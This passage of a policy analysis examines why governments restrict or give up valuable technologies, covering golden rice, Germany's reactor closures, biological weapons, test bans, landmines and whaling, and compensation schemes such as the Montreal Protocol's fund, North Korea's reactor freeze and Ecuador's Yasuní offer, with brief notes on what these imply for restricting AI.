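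This calculation assumes that India could have planted golden rice in 2002, which anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and rice researcher Dominic Glover dispute. They found that golden rice still yielded less than ordinary rice in 2016, according to *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, a release from Stone's university, WashU. Activists destroyed a test plot in 2013, but Stone argues in Genetic Literacy Project's *Anti-GMO activists can't be blamed for Golden Rice's unfulfilled promise* (2016) that this had little effect on approval. In 2020 he and Glover called the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly". After surveying or interviewing more than 115 Filipino rice farmers, they also doubted that farmers would be as willing to plant it as its backers assumed, according to WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*.

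Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that experienced breeders had expected a variety by 2002 and that regulation slowed them down. Regulators approve each insertion of the new genes separately, and approval is expensive, so breeders had to choose one insertion and cross it into local varieties instead of testing many at once. Some evidence supports this. The first insertion that the International Rice Research Institute took into large field trials yielded less than local varieties, and breeders had to start again with another, which the Philippines later approved. Poor yields and regulation are therefore not entirely separate explanations.

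Stone and Glover are right that no variety was ready in 2002, so India lost fewer than the estimated 1.4 million life-years to opposition and regulation, though nobody can say how many fewer. Their argument is weaker for the Philippines after 2021, because the government had approved a variety and farmers had begun to grow it. The only estimate of what Filipinos lose, $16 million to $88 million a year, comes from a 2004 study that Wesseler and Zilberman cite. Vitamin A deficiency has since become less common there, so the actual loss may be smaller.

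### Capsules and fortified food

The Philippines reduced vitamin A deficiency without golden rice. Health workers can give young children high-dose capsules twice a year, and food companies can add vitamin A to cooking oil, sugar or flour. Neither requires farmers to change what they plant. But capsules help only the children health workers reach, and fortified food helps only those whose families buy it. Wesseler and Zilberman cite estimates that golden rice would cost $3 to $19 per healthy life-year saved in India, much less than the alternatives.

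The estimate of 2.3 million life-years accounts for India's existing capsule programme, but not for what a larger one could have done. This omission matters more than the dispute over 2002, because a government that could reach most deficient children with capsules would lose little by refusing the rice. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that golden rice is unnecessary wherever affordable alternatives work, but point out that deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa decades after capsules became available.

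### Why the restrictions went ahead

In both cases, the total benefit given up seems to have mattered less than who lost it and whether they knew. The closures cost Germany €3 billion to €8 billion a year, or about €70 to €200 for each of its 41 million households. That is at least as much as the Clinton administration expected Kyoto to add to an American family's energy bill. But very little of the German cost appeared on bills. The closures raised wholesale electricity prices by $1.80 per megawatt-hour, so a household using 3.5 megawatt-hours a year would have paid about $6 more. Most of the rest was a small increase in everyone's risk of dying from heart or lung disease, and no family could know that a particular death was due to the closures.

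In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people greatly overestimate the likelihood and death toll of nuclear accidents, and suggest that air pollution may be less noticeable. They did not test whether knowing about the pollution deaths would have changed Germans' minds. There is some evidence that a visible loss changed opinion. After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022 and energy bills rose sharply, a poll for the broadcaster ARD in April 2023 found that 59 per cent thought closing the last reactors was wrong, though they were probably thinking of prices and energy security rather than pollution.

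The evidence that a vivid risk mattered is stronger for Germany. The government reversed its nuclear policy within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, although nothing about German reactors had changed. But it mostly brought back an earlier plan, so Fukushima explains the phase-out only in combination with the decades of opposition before it. Golden rice had no comparable accident. Its opponents only had to raise doubts, and in Wesseler and Zilberman's model, doubts delay approval most when a decision is close.

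The owners of the German reactors did know they had lost. Their operating profit fell by about $1.6 billion a year, while most other electricity producers earned more. They went to court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion. Because they were few and the policy was popular, they could win compensation but could not stop the closures.

The idea that the people who lost out had little political voice fits golden rice better than Germany, where polluted air affected ordinary voters. In the Philippines, poor children stood to gain most, and the inventors had given the technology away, so no company was losing large sales. Wesseler and Zilberman argue that golden rice had no lobby as powerful as its opponents. Its supporters included two research institutes and more than 100 Nobel laureates, but these were not the parents of the children going blind. Nobody has measured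 how much difference a stronger lobby would have made.

The best-documented reason the Philippines gave up golden rice is legal. The judges wanted proof of safety and treated the lack of scientific certainty as grounds for a ban. Under that test, the number of children the rice would help hardly matters. In the asbestos case, by contrast, American judges had required the EPA to justify its ban.

The GM crops that farmers already grow have fared better. Filipino farmers planted GM corn on 741,000 hectares in 2025, and ISAAA reports a survey finding that it raised productivity by 30 per cent on average. These farmers know that they would lose income if the crop were banned. Eggplant growers would also have gained from an insect-resistant crop, but few had grown it when the court stopped its use. India likewise allows GM cotton, which its farmers have grown for more than 20 years, but blocked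 GM eggplant in 2010 before farmers could plant it commercially. Fear of GM food could also explain this pattern, since Filipinos feed much of their corn to animals and Indians grow cotton mainly for its fibre.

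## Biological weapons, nuclear tests, landmines and whaling: restraint after value had fallen

Germany closed reactors that could have kept producing cheap power for years, but governments that give up a weapon or an industry often lose far less. Many people suspect that governments give up only what they no longer need, which would make past bans poor evidence about technologies that people still want. Testing this requires knowing how much each technology was still worth, and to which countries, when governments gave it up.

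### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research on them to defence, such as vaccines. The army had been developing these weapons since the Second World War. They used bacteria, viruses and fungi to infect people, animals or crops.

A summary that National Security Council staff wrote for a meeting on 30 October explains why officials were ready to do without biological weapons. A small amount of an agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could reliably predict the effects or confine them to the target. Retaliation would be slow, because the army would have to detect the attack, deliver its own weapons and wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined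 military utility", but that agents that only disabled people might help in a first strike on an unprepared "third world" enemy.

The weapons were cheap, but the staff thought the political damage from keeping a full arsenal "unacceptable" and saw no military advantage to offset it. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended research for defence only.

The same officials saw more military value in chemical weapons than in biological ones. Nerve gas acts quickly enough to use on a battlefield, and the threat of retaliation would force an attacker to fight in masks and heavy clothing. The Defense Department wanted to keep a stock as a deterrent, and Nixon gave up only the first use of lethal chemical weapons. In the 1990s, after the Cold War, the United States agreed to destroy them all. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of both kinds of weapon in war, and both were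 widely feared, so the difference in military value probably explains why Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept chemical ones.

Biological weapons were worth more to countries without nuclear weapons. Secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared hostile poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". A ban would deny those countries a cheap substitute for nuclear weapons, while countries with nuclear weapons would give up little. Britain had stopped developing biological weapons in the 1950s, soon after its first nuclear test.

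Britain then proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it for nearly two decades. Five military facilities and almost 50 other institutes and factories worked on the weapons, many under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the decision to build the programme to about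 the time of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, and explains that Soviet scientists wanted to use genetic engineering to make strains more useful to an army than natural ones.

The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it had as much reason as the United States to consider biological weapons redundant. Its leaders reached the opposite conclusion, partly because they expected biological weapons to improve and partly because they misjudged the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes historians Milton Leitenberg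 and Raymond Zilinskas, who think this belief may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax.

### Nuclear tests

In the 1950s and early 1960s, American, Soviet and British nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found some of it in milk and children's teeth. The three governments tried to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. In 1963 they instead banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

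Underground tests were a good substitute for tests in the atmosphere. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its 1,030 tests after the treaty, all of them underground. These tests cost more, and they could not show how a high-altitude explosion would affect missiles and radar. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, told senators that the lack of this information would hold back missile defence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the government kept up a vigorous underground programme, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. France, which had first tested a bomb in 1960, and China, which had yet to test one, refused to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

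By 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, the United States had a substitute for underground tests as well. Its laboratories simulate explosions on computers, fire lasers at pellets of fuel, and run experiments on plutonium that stop short of a chain reaction. Engineers check the simulations against data from past tests, so this substitute is most useful to the countries that have tested most. France carried out its last six tests in 1995 and 1996, partly to collect data for simulations, and then signed the treaty.

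India had tested only once, in 1974, and refused to sign the test ban treaty, complaining that it would let the established powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories. In May 1998 it carried out five more explosions. The government said they would help its scientists develop computer simulations, and soon announced that it would stop testing.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Some opponents doubted that simulation could show whether ageing warheads would still work, and others doubted that monitors could detect small secret tests. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. In October 2025 President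 Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume, but his energy secretary later said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

The testing powers also gained from a ban. A country with a large store of test data preserves its lead when it stops its rivals from testing. Both test bans restricted the established powers much less than they restricted newcomers.

### Landmines

The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or touches them. Its members may still use mines designed for vehicles, and charges that a soldier sets off by hand. These substitutes weakened the military argument for the banned mines. A 1996 study of 26 past conflicts for the International Committee of the Red Cross also weakened it, finding little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome of those conflicts.

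Most of the countries that joined the Mine Ban Treaty did not face a strong enemy across a land border. Others, such as Cambodia and Mozambique, had reason to oppose mines because many were buried in their own fields, and treaty members promised to help clear them. The United States refused to join because it was committed to defending South Korea, where mines lie along the border with the North. Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas also stayed out. Finland, which has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, joined only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

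Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some countries to reconsider the military value of landmines. Dense Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive the following year. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the terms do not allow a country at war to leave until the war ends. About 160 countries remain members.

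All six of these countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and none had suggested leaving while the threat looked remote. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, and its foreign minister argued that weakening the treaty would reduce the stigma on mines elsewhere. Mines may also be worth less to Norway than to Finland, because Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north.

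### Whaling

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body that sets catch limits for its member countries, voted to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. By then whalers had reduced the blue whales around Antarctica to less than 1 per cent of their original number. The world's annual catch had fallen from about 66,000 whales in 1961–62 to roughly 15,000. Margarine and soap makers had replaced whale oil with vegetable oils, and Britain and the Netherlands had sold or scrapped their Antarctic fleets in the 1960s.

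The International Whaling Commission approved the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. The opponents included Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union, which still had whaling industries. Most of the countries in favour did not, and several had joined the Commission only in the previous few years. In 1972, when whaling countries made up a larger share of its members, the Commission had refused a United Nations conference's call for a ten-year halt. Both the value of whaling and the membership changed in that decade, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

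Members that object to a Commission decision in time need not follow it. Norway objected and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to exclude its boats from American fishing grounds, which were worth far more to Japan than whaling. It kept killing whales under permits for scientific research, sold the meat, and in 2019 left the Commission to hunt commercially in its own waters. By then Japanese people ate only a few thousand tonnes of whale meat a year, compared with more than 200,000 in the early 1960s.

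Whaling's lost value explains why the moratorium was adopted better than why it has lasted. The minke whale, a smaller species that whalers had long ignored, was still plentiful in 1982. In the 1990s the Commission's scientists developed a cautious method for setting catch limits for such species, and the members accepted it in principle but never used it to permit a hunt. Many voters in countries such as Australia and Britain had come to think that killing whales was wrong even if the species was safe. Their governments could act on that belief with little economic harm, because almost nobody at home earned a living from whaling.

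### Separating lost value from stigma

The claim that states give up only what they no longer need is easy to make true by definition, because a sceptic can always say that a government must not have needed a weapon it gave up. A fair test requires evidence of the weapon's value that is independent of the decision to give it up, such as internal reviews, military spending, or the choices of similar countries.

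Even with such evidence, stigma and lost value can be impossible to separate as causes. Suppose a weapon is worth 20 a year to an army and costs 5 to maintain, so its net value is 15. Its stigma does the government 4 a year of harm through lost votes and worse relations with allies. The government keeps the weapon because 15 is more than 4. Then a better weapon appears, the old one's value falls to 8 and its net value to 3, and the government gives it up. It would have kept the weapon if there had been no stigma, or if the weapon's value had not fallen. Both causes were necessary, so neither can be singled out as the one responsible.

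The 1969 summary fits this pattern, since officials weighed political drawbacks against military advantages and found few advantages. For the five countries that left the landmine treaty, the balance shifted the other way. The stigma on mines had probably not fallen much, but the value of mines to those countries had risen enough to outweigh it.

Stigma can also lower a weapon's value over time. An army that expects never to use a weapon stops training with it and paying for improvements, so decades later officials may truthfully report that it is of little use. The United States stopped its offensive biological weapons work in 1969, four years before scientists first moved genes between bacteria. If the Soviets were right to expect biological weapons to become more valuable, the United States gave them up shortly before that happened. The 1969 summary does not estimate that future value.

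The American decision then held, which is the best evidence against the sceptic among these four cases. By 1980 the US government publicly suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, after an anthrax outbreak near a military site in Sverdlovsk, but it never resumed its own programme. American nuclear weapons made this restraint easier, though they had not stopped the Soviet Union from breaking the convention. Restraint that meant giving up little at first can therefore last after the value of what was given up rises, but the landmine withdrawals show that it does not always do so.

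### Maas's catalogue

Four cases are too few to settle the matter. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many technologies that people delayed or abandoned although others at the time thought them inevitable. Maas has also published a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need more study.

The essay sorts the cases into 16 groups. Six are delays, most of which were not restraint. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. The one clear government decision is Japan's restriction of firearms for about 250 years. Japan had little need for them during a long internal peace, and it rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

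The other ten groups are technologies that governments deliberately abandoned or never pursued. The second column below gives the most likely explanation of why each was not worth pursuing, or what else stopped it.

| Abandoned technology | Likely reason | Still valuable to whoever gave it up? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear-powered cruise missiles and space-based missile defence | Ballistic missiles did the first job; the second was unproven | Doubtful |
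| Weather control in the Vietnam War | Uncertain effect, public exposure | Doubtful |
| Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | Existing bombs could already destroy any city | No |
| Most national nuclear weapons programmes | Cost, alliances, pressure, domestic opposition | Often |
| Radioactive dust as a weapon | Nuclear and chemical weapons worked better | No |
| OGAS, a Soviet computer network | Rivalry between ministries | Probably, but not dangerous |
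| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | To some countries |
| Copper needles in orbit for reflecting radio signals | Communications satellites | No |
| French hovertrains and nuclear-powered aircraft | Fast conventional trains, missiles | No |
| A US military programme to build thinking machines | Slow progress | Not at the time |

Only the nuclear weapons programmes clearly pass the test, though biological weapons partly do. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Sweden could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s. It dropped the idea as it became clear that a bomb would take resources from its other forces and as public opposition grew, though its leaders also expected American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack. Other governments gave up their programmes in exchange for security guarantees or civilian reactors.

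Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Maas attributes the end of the missile projects to concern about risk and to treaty commitments, and the 1972 treaty on missile defence did constrain American designers. Russia now claims to have tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile, so its leaders evidently see a use for one. Maas also warns against assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable and that governments would have raced for it if it had been. People forget the weapons that nobody built, so the record probably understates how often restraint occurred. But he concedes that genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure explains only "a few cases".

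### Grace's list

Katja Grace, a founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists ten kinds of technology, most of them civilian, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She guesses that they are economically valuable, and people have slowed them down out of concern for safety or ethics.

Medical research, nuclear power and genetic modification are clearly still examples of restraint on valuable technology, including Germany's reactors and the Philippines' golden rice. Grace cites American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. The harm done by the ban is uncertain, because no company has brought such a vaccine to market in the two decades since the ban ended.

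Two more of Grace's examples partly hold up. Some European countries banned fracking, a way of extracting gas from shale, but then imported gas fracked elsewhere. Grace doubts her own entry for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, writing that "maybe these just aren't useful". The other five are human cloning and gene editing, new recreational drugs, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), research on human subjects, and fields that scientists find embarrassing. These may well be valuable, but for most of them nobody has measured how much people lost by restricting them.

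Grace's colleagues have examined three cases more closely. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and the value of nuclear power in countries that resisted it at $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The third case is vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

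These sums measure the value to society, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* doubts that anyone could have captured most of it. Pfizer would have earned little more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not changing that fast. Much of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air, which no company can charge for. The officials who decide also have an incentive to refuse, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something good.

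This suggests a narrower version of the sceptic's claim. Governments do give up technologies that are valuable to the public, as Germany did, but they seldom give up one that is still valuable to the decision-makers or to an organised group that can put pressure on them. Whaling fits this well because the governments that voted for the moratorium had few whalers to answer to. American restraint on biological weapons after 1980 and Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons fit less well, because the military might have gained something in both cases.

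On this narrower claim, AI is hard to restrict. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of AI's value than anyone could capture from nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas adds in a Verfassungsblog essay that governments more easily abandoned technologies that took a long time to build and earned nothing during development, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

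## Paying countries to give up a technology

A government may give up a technology it still values if other governments compensate it. Rich countries have paid poorer ones to abandon CFCs, and countries with nuclear technology have offered it to those that forgo nuclear weapons. North Korea froze its reactors for eight years in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. Ecuador offered to leave oil in the ground for $3.6 billion but received almost nothing.

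### How much to pay

If a substitute exists, the payers can cover its extra cost; otherwise they have to replace the income the country gives up, which is usually far more. In the earlier worked example, giving up the technology costs 12 a year with a substitute and 90 without one. If the 40 a year of harm fell on other countries, they would pay 12 to end it but not 90, so without a substitute no payment could satisfy both sides.

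A country that would also benefit from the restriction needs less compensation. If ending the harm were worth 5 a year to its own people, it should accept 7 a year instead of 12. But it has an incentive to understate that benefit and exaggerate its costs.

Any payment also depends on a baseline, meaning what the country would have done without the money, which nobody can observe. A country that would have made 100 tonnes of a chemical can claim that it planned to make 150. Past output is harder to invent, but if negotiators choose future years as the baseline, factories can raise their output in time. Something similar happened under the Kyoto Protocol, which let companies in rich countries buy credits for emission cuts in poorer ones. Factories that made the coolant HCFC-22 also produced a powerful greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as waste, and could destroy it cheaply. The credits became worth more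 than the coolant, and some factories seem to have made extra coolant so that they could destroy more waste.

Even with an honest baseline, payers can waste money on changes that would have happened anyway. Mexican spray-can makers, for example, gave up CFCs because the alternatives were cheaper, so they would not have needed a grant. If payers spend $1 million each to convert ten factories, and four of the owners were already about to convert, they get six extra conversions for $10 million, or about $1.7 million each.

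Either side may also back out. If the payers pay in full at the start, the recipient can keep the money and go back to the technology. If they pay only at the end, the recipient may give up the technology and never be paid. Instalments limit what each side can lose, but they work best when each step is hard to reverse. A company is unlikely to rebuild a scrapped production line, whereas any later government can drill for oil that an earlier one left in the ground.

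### Why China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol at first offered developing countries only extra time to comply and a vague promise of help, and China and India refused to join. They used few CFCs, but by 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India four. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) cites forecasts that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four kept to the treaty.

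Both governments pointed out that rich countries had caused the problem. Those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 per cent of its CFCs. An official of China's environmental agency accepted that ozone loss would hurt the Chinese more than anyone, but said that "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

India also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make, including some that the treaty's members expected to replace again within a few decades. Those companies did not want to hand over their patents. Two-thirds of India's users of ozone-depleting substances were small or informal businesses, many barely profitable, and officials did not know how to find them all. Some Indians saw the treaty as "green imperialism" that shifted blame from DuPont to poor people with refrigerators.

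In London in June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, paid for by rich countries, and to transfer the best available substitutes to developing countries. The first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of switching to a substitute, as the members define them. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes new equipment, patents, retraining, research to adapt a technology to local conditions and, for a limited period, more expensive raw materials. The fund subtracts any savings and pays for the cheapest effective option.

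A hypothetical factory that makes 100,000 refrigerators a year with 80 tonnes of CFCs might apply for the following grant.

| Item | Thousand dollars |
| --- | --- |
| New equipment for foam and coolant | 600 |
| Patents and designs | 50 |
| Retraining | 50 |
| Dearer materials, $1 per refrigerator for two years | 200 |
| Electricity saved by the new equipment over two years | −50 |
| Grant | 850 |

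This comes to about $10.60 for each kilogram of annual CFC use that the factory eliminates. The fund's Executive Committee limits this figure for different industries. The grant does not cover the whole loss, because the owner pays the extra dollar per refrigerator from the third year and bears the loss of any sales while workers change the equipment.

Companies that made the chemicals could claim compensation for closing a plant early, which is closer to payment for lost income. In 1999 the Executive Committee agreed to pay China $150 million over about ten years to end its CFC production. It paid in yearly instalments after auditors checked that output was falling.

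The baseline for CFCs in developing countries was their average use in 1995–97. Countries knew this years ahead, so they had reason to use more in those years. The fund's Executive Committee reduced this incentive by refusing to pay for converting equipment installed after July 1995. It also examined projects closely. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, recounts that at its third meeting the committee rejected every work programme from the UN agencies and the World Bank because they were confusing and overlapped.

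It is much harder to tell what a company would have done without a grant. An evaluation by the GEF, a separate international fund that also pays the incremental costs of environmental projects, found "much confusion" among its users. Some thought incremental cost was a way of reasoning about a project, while others thought it was a calculation. The Multilateral Fund's task is easier because most of its grants are for particular machines with known prices.

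The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that by the end of 2025 rich countries had pledged $5.14 billion, of which the fund had approved $4.49 billion for spending and paid out $3.90 billion. With this money, developing countries eliminated about 510,000 tonnes a year of production and use, weighted by damage to ozone. The approved funding comes to nearly $9 a kilogram, though it also covers work on HFCs and the running of national ozone offices. The average project cost about $420,000. Much of the money went to companies in rich countries that sold the new equipment and chemicals, which DeSombre thinks made industry more willing to support the Montreal Protocol.

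Paying to close factories did not stop new ones from opening illegally. In 2018, eight years after the ban took full effect, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were higher than they should have been. A British campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, traced them to illegal production and use in China, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024). China then acted against the producers. Scientists could detect the cheating because CFCs stay in the air for decades and have almost no natural source.

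### The fund or the trade measures?

Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, partly because of its fund for developing countries and partly because it limited trade with non-members. The trade limits were in the 1987 text, but China and India joined only after members added the fund in 1990. This suggests that the limits alone were not enough to persuade them, but it doesn't prove it, because the limits were only beginning to take effect in 1990 and restricted more of a non-member's trade as more countries joined.

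The trade sanctions and the fund mattered to different businesses. Chinese refrigerator makers exported much of their output and needed access to members' markets, so many would probably have given up CFCs without a grant. Foam makers sold mostly within China, and Pfluger reports that the fund's money was the key factor for them. India exported few of these goods, so the fund and the promise of technology probably mattered more there, although Pfluger thinks India also wanted to avoid the sanctions.

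A small country with no CFC factory faced a simpler choice, because outside the treaty it would have lost most of its suppliers. Countries that use very little of the controlled chemicals have received only about $350 million from the fund, or 8 per cent of the total. Many of them would probably have joined for trade reasons alone, while the fund best explains why the large producers joined. Pfluger considers the payments the main reason China and India joined, but he accepts Barrett's view that payments are likely to work only alongside a credible penalty.

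### Civilian nuclear technology for forgoing weapons

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members that can help them develop it promise to do so. The countries that already had nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Some proposals to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept limits are modelled on this bargain.

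The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify how much a country should receive for giving up the bomb. The bomb's value depends on a country's enemies and allies, and a power reactor does not protect a country from attack. Only about 30 countries run nuclear power stations, so most members have gained little from the promise of reactors. Many joined because they had no prospect of building a bomb and did not want their neighbours to get one. For West Germany and Japan, American protection mattered more than help with reactors.

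Help with civilian nuclear technology can also give a country the means to make a bomb. In the 1950s Canada supplied India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the explosion "peaceful". India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not break it, but countries that have joined receive similar technology.

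After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to be careful about selling equipment that enriches uranium or extracts plutonium. These limits made the exchange safer but less valuable to developing countries, many of which complained that the exporters were breaking their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group let its members sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which still had not joined the treaty. If a country can get reactors while keeping the bomb, the offer of reactors gives others less reason to forgo the bomb.

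Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help leads to weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power have seldom gone on to build a bomb, because other governments watch them more closely and they have more to lose from sanctions.

### North Korea's freeze, 1994–2002

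North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1993, after inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, it threatened to leave. In October 1994 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States, agreeing to freeze its one working reactor at Yongbyon, two larger ones under construction and the plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. In return, the United States agreed to organise the building of two modern reactors by 2003 and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready.

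The agreement described the oil as making up for the energy lost through the freeze, and the negotiators measured that loss generously. Burning 500,000 tonnes of oil yields about 2 terawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what the three frozen reactors would have produced in a year at their planned combined capacity of 255 megawatts. Only one of them was working at the time, and its capacity was 5 megawatts. The two new reactors would have supplied 2,000 megawatts, almost eight times the capacity that North Korea was giving up. The United States cared much more about stopping the plutonium, which could have supplied dozens of bombs a year, than about matching the lost electricity.

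A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan delivered about 3.5 million tonnes of oil, often late. The reactors were expected to cost about $4.6 billion, most of it from South Korea. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress, and many of them saw the deal as a reward for blackmail. Congress was slow to approve money for the oil and attached conditions. The consortium did not start pouring concrete for the first reactor until August 2002, when the project should have been nearly finished.

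North Korea had meanwhile been secretly trying to enrich uranium, another way to make a bomb. In October 2002 American officials confronted it and said it had admitted this, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted plutonium from fuel rods stored at Yongbyon, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. The consortium abandoned the reactors that year, after spending about $1.5 billion on them.

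Critics of the agreement blame North Korea's cheating. Its defenders point to the late deliveries and to President Bush's hostility, which gave North Korea reason to doubt it would ever get the reactors or normal relations. Both explanations are plausible. The freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which was a lot to get in exchange for the oil. But the agreement left the fuel rods in the country until the new reactors were well advanced, so North Korea could undo the freeze within months, after the consortium had spent money it could not recover.

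### Ecuador's oil

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, a part of the Amazon rainforest with some of the world's most varied wildlife and people who avoid contact with outsiders. He asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what the country expected to lose by not drilling. That was roughly $4 a barrel, or $9 for each of the 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that burning the oil would release.

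The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) set up a trust fund for the money in 2010. By August 2013 it had received about $13 million, less than 0.5 per cent of what Correa had asked for, and donors had pledged only about $100 million more. Correa ended the scheme, saying that "the world has failed us", and the state oil company began pumping in 2016.

Contributions were voluntary, and each government could hope that others would pay. Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but its development minister refused to contribute, partly because he feared that other countries would also ask for money not to exploit their resources. Contributors also could not tell whether Ecuador would have drilled without their money. Correa had openly prepared to drill if the payments fell short, which made the threat believable but also made the offer look like a demand for ransom. Ecuador promised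 to refund larger contributors if a later government drilled, but a refund would not have restored the forest.

The climate benefit was small and uncertain. The world emits 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in about four days, and other producers could have pumped more to replace Ecuador's oil. Donors who cared mainly about the forest had a stronger reason to pay, but few governments gave much.

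In a referendum in August 2023, about 59 per cent of voters in Ecuador chose to end drilling in the field, which supplied more than a tenth of the country's oil, without any offer of compensation. The Constitutional Court had given the government a year to stop, but it planned to take several years and had closed only a small fraction of the wells by 2025.

### Why the ozone fund did better

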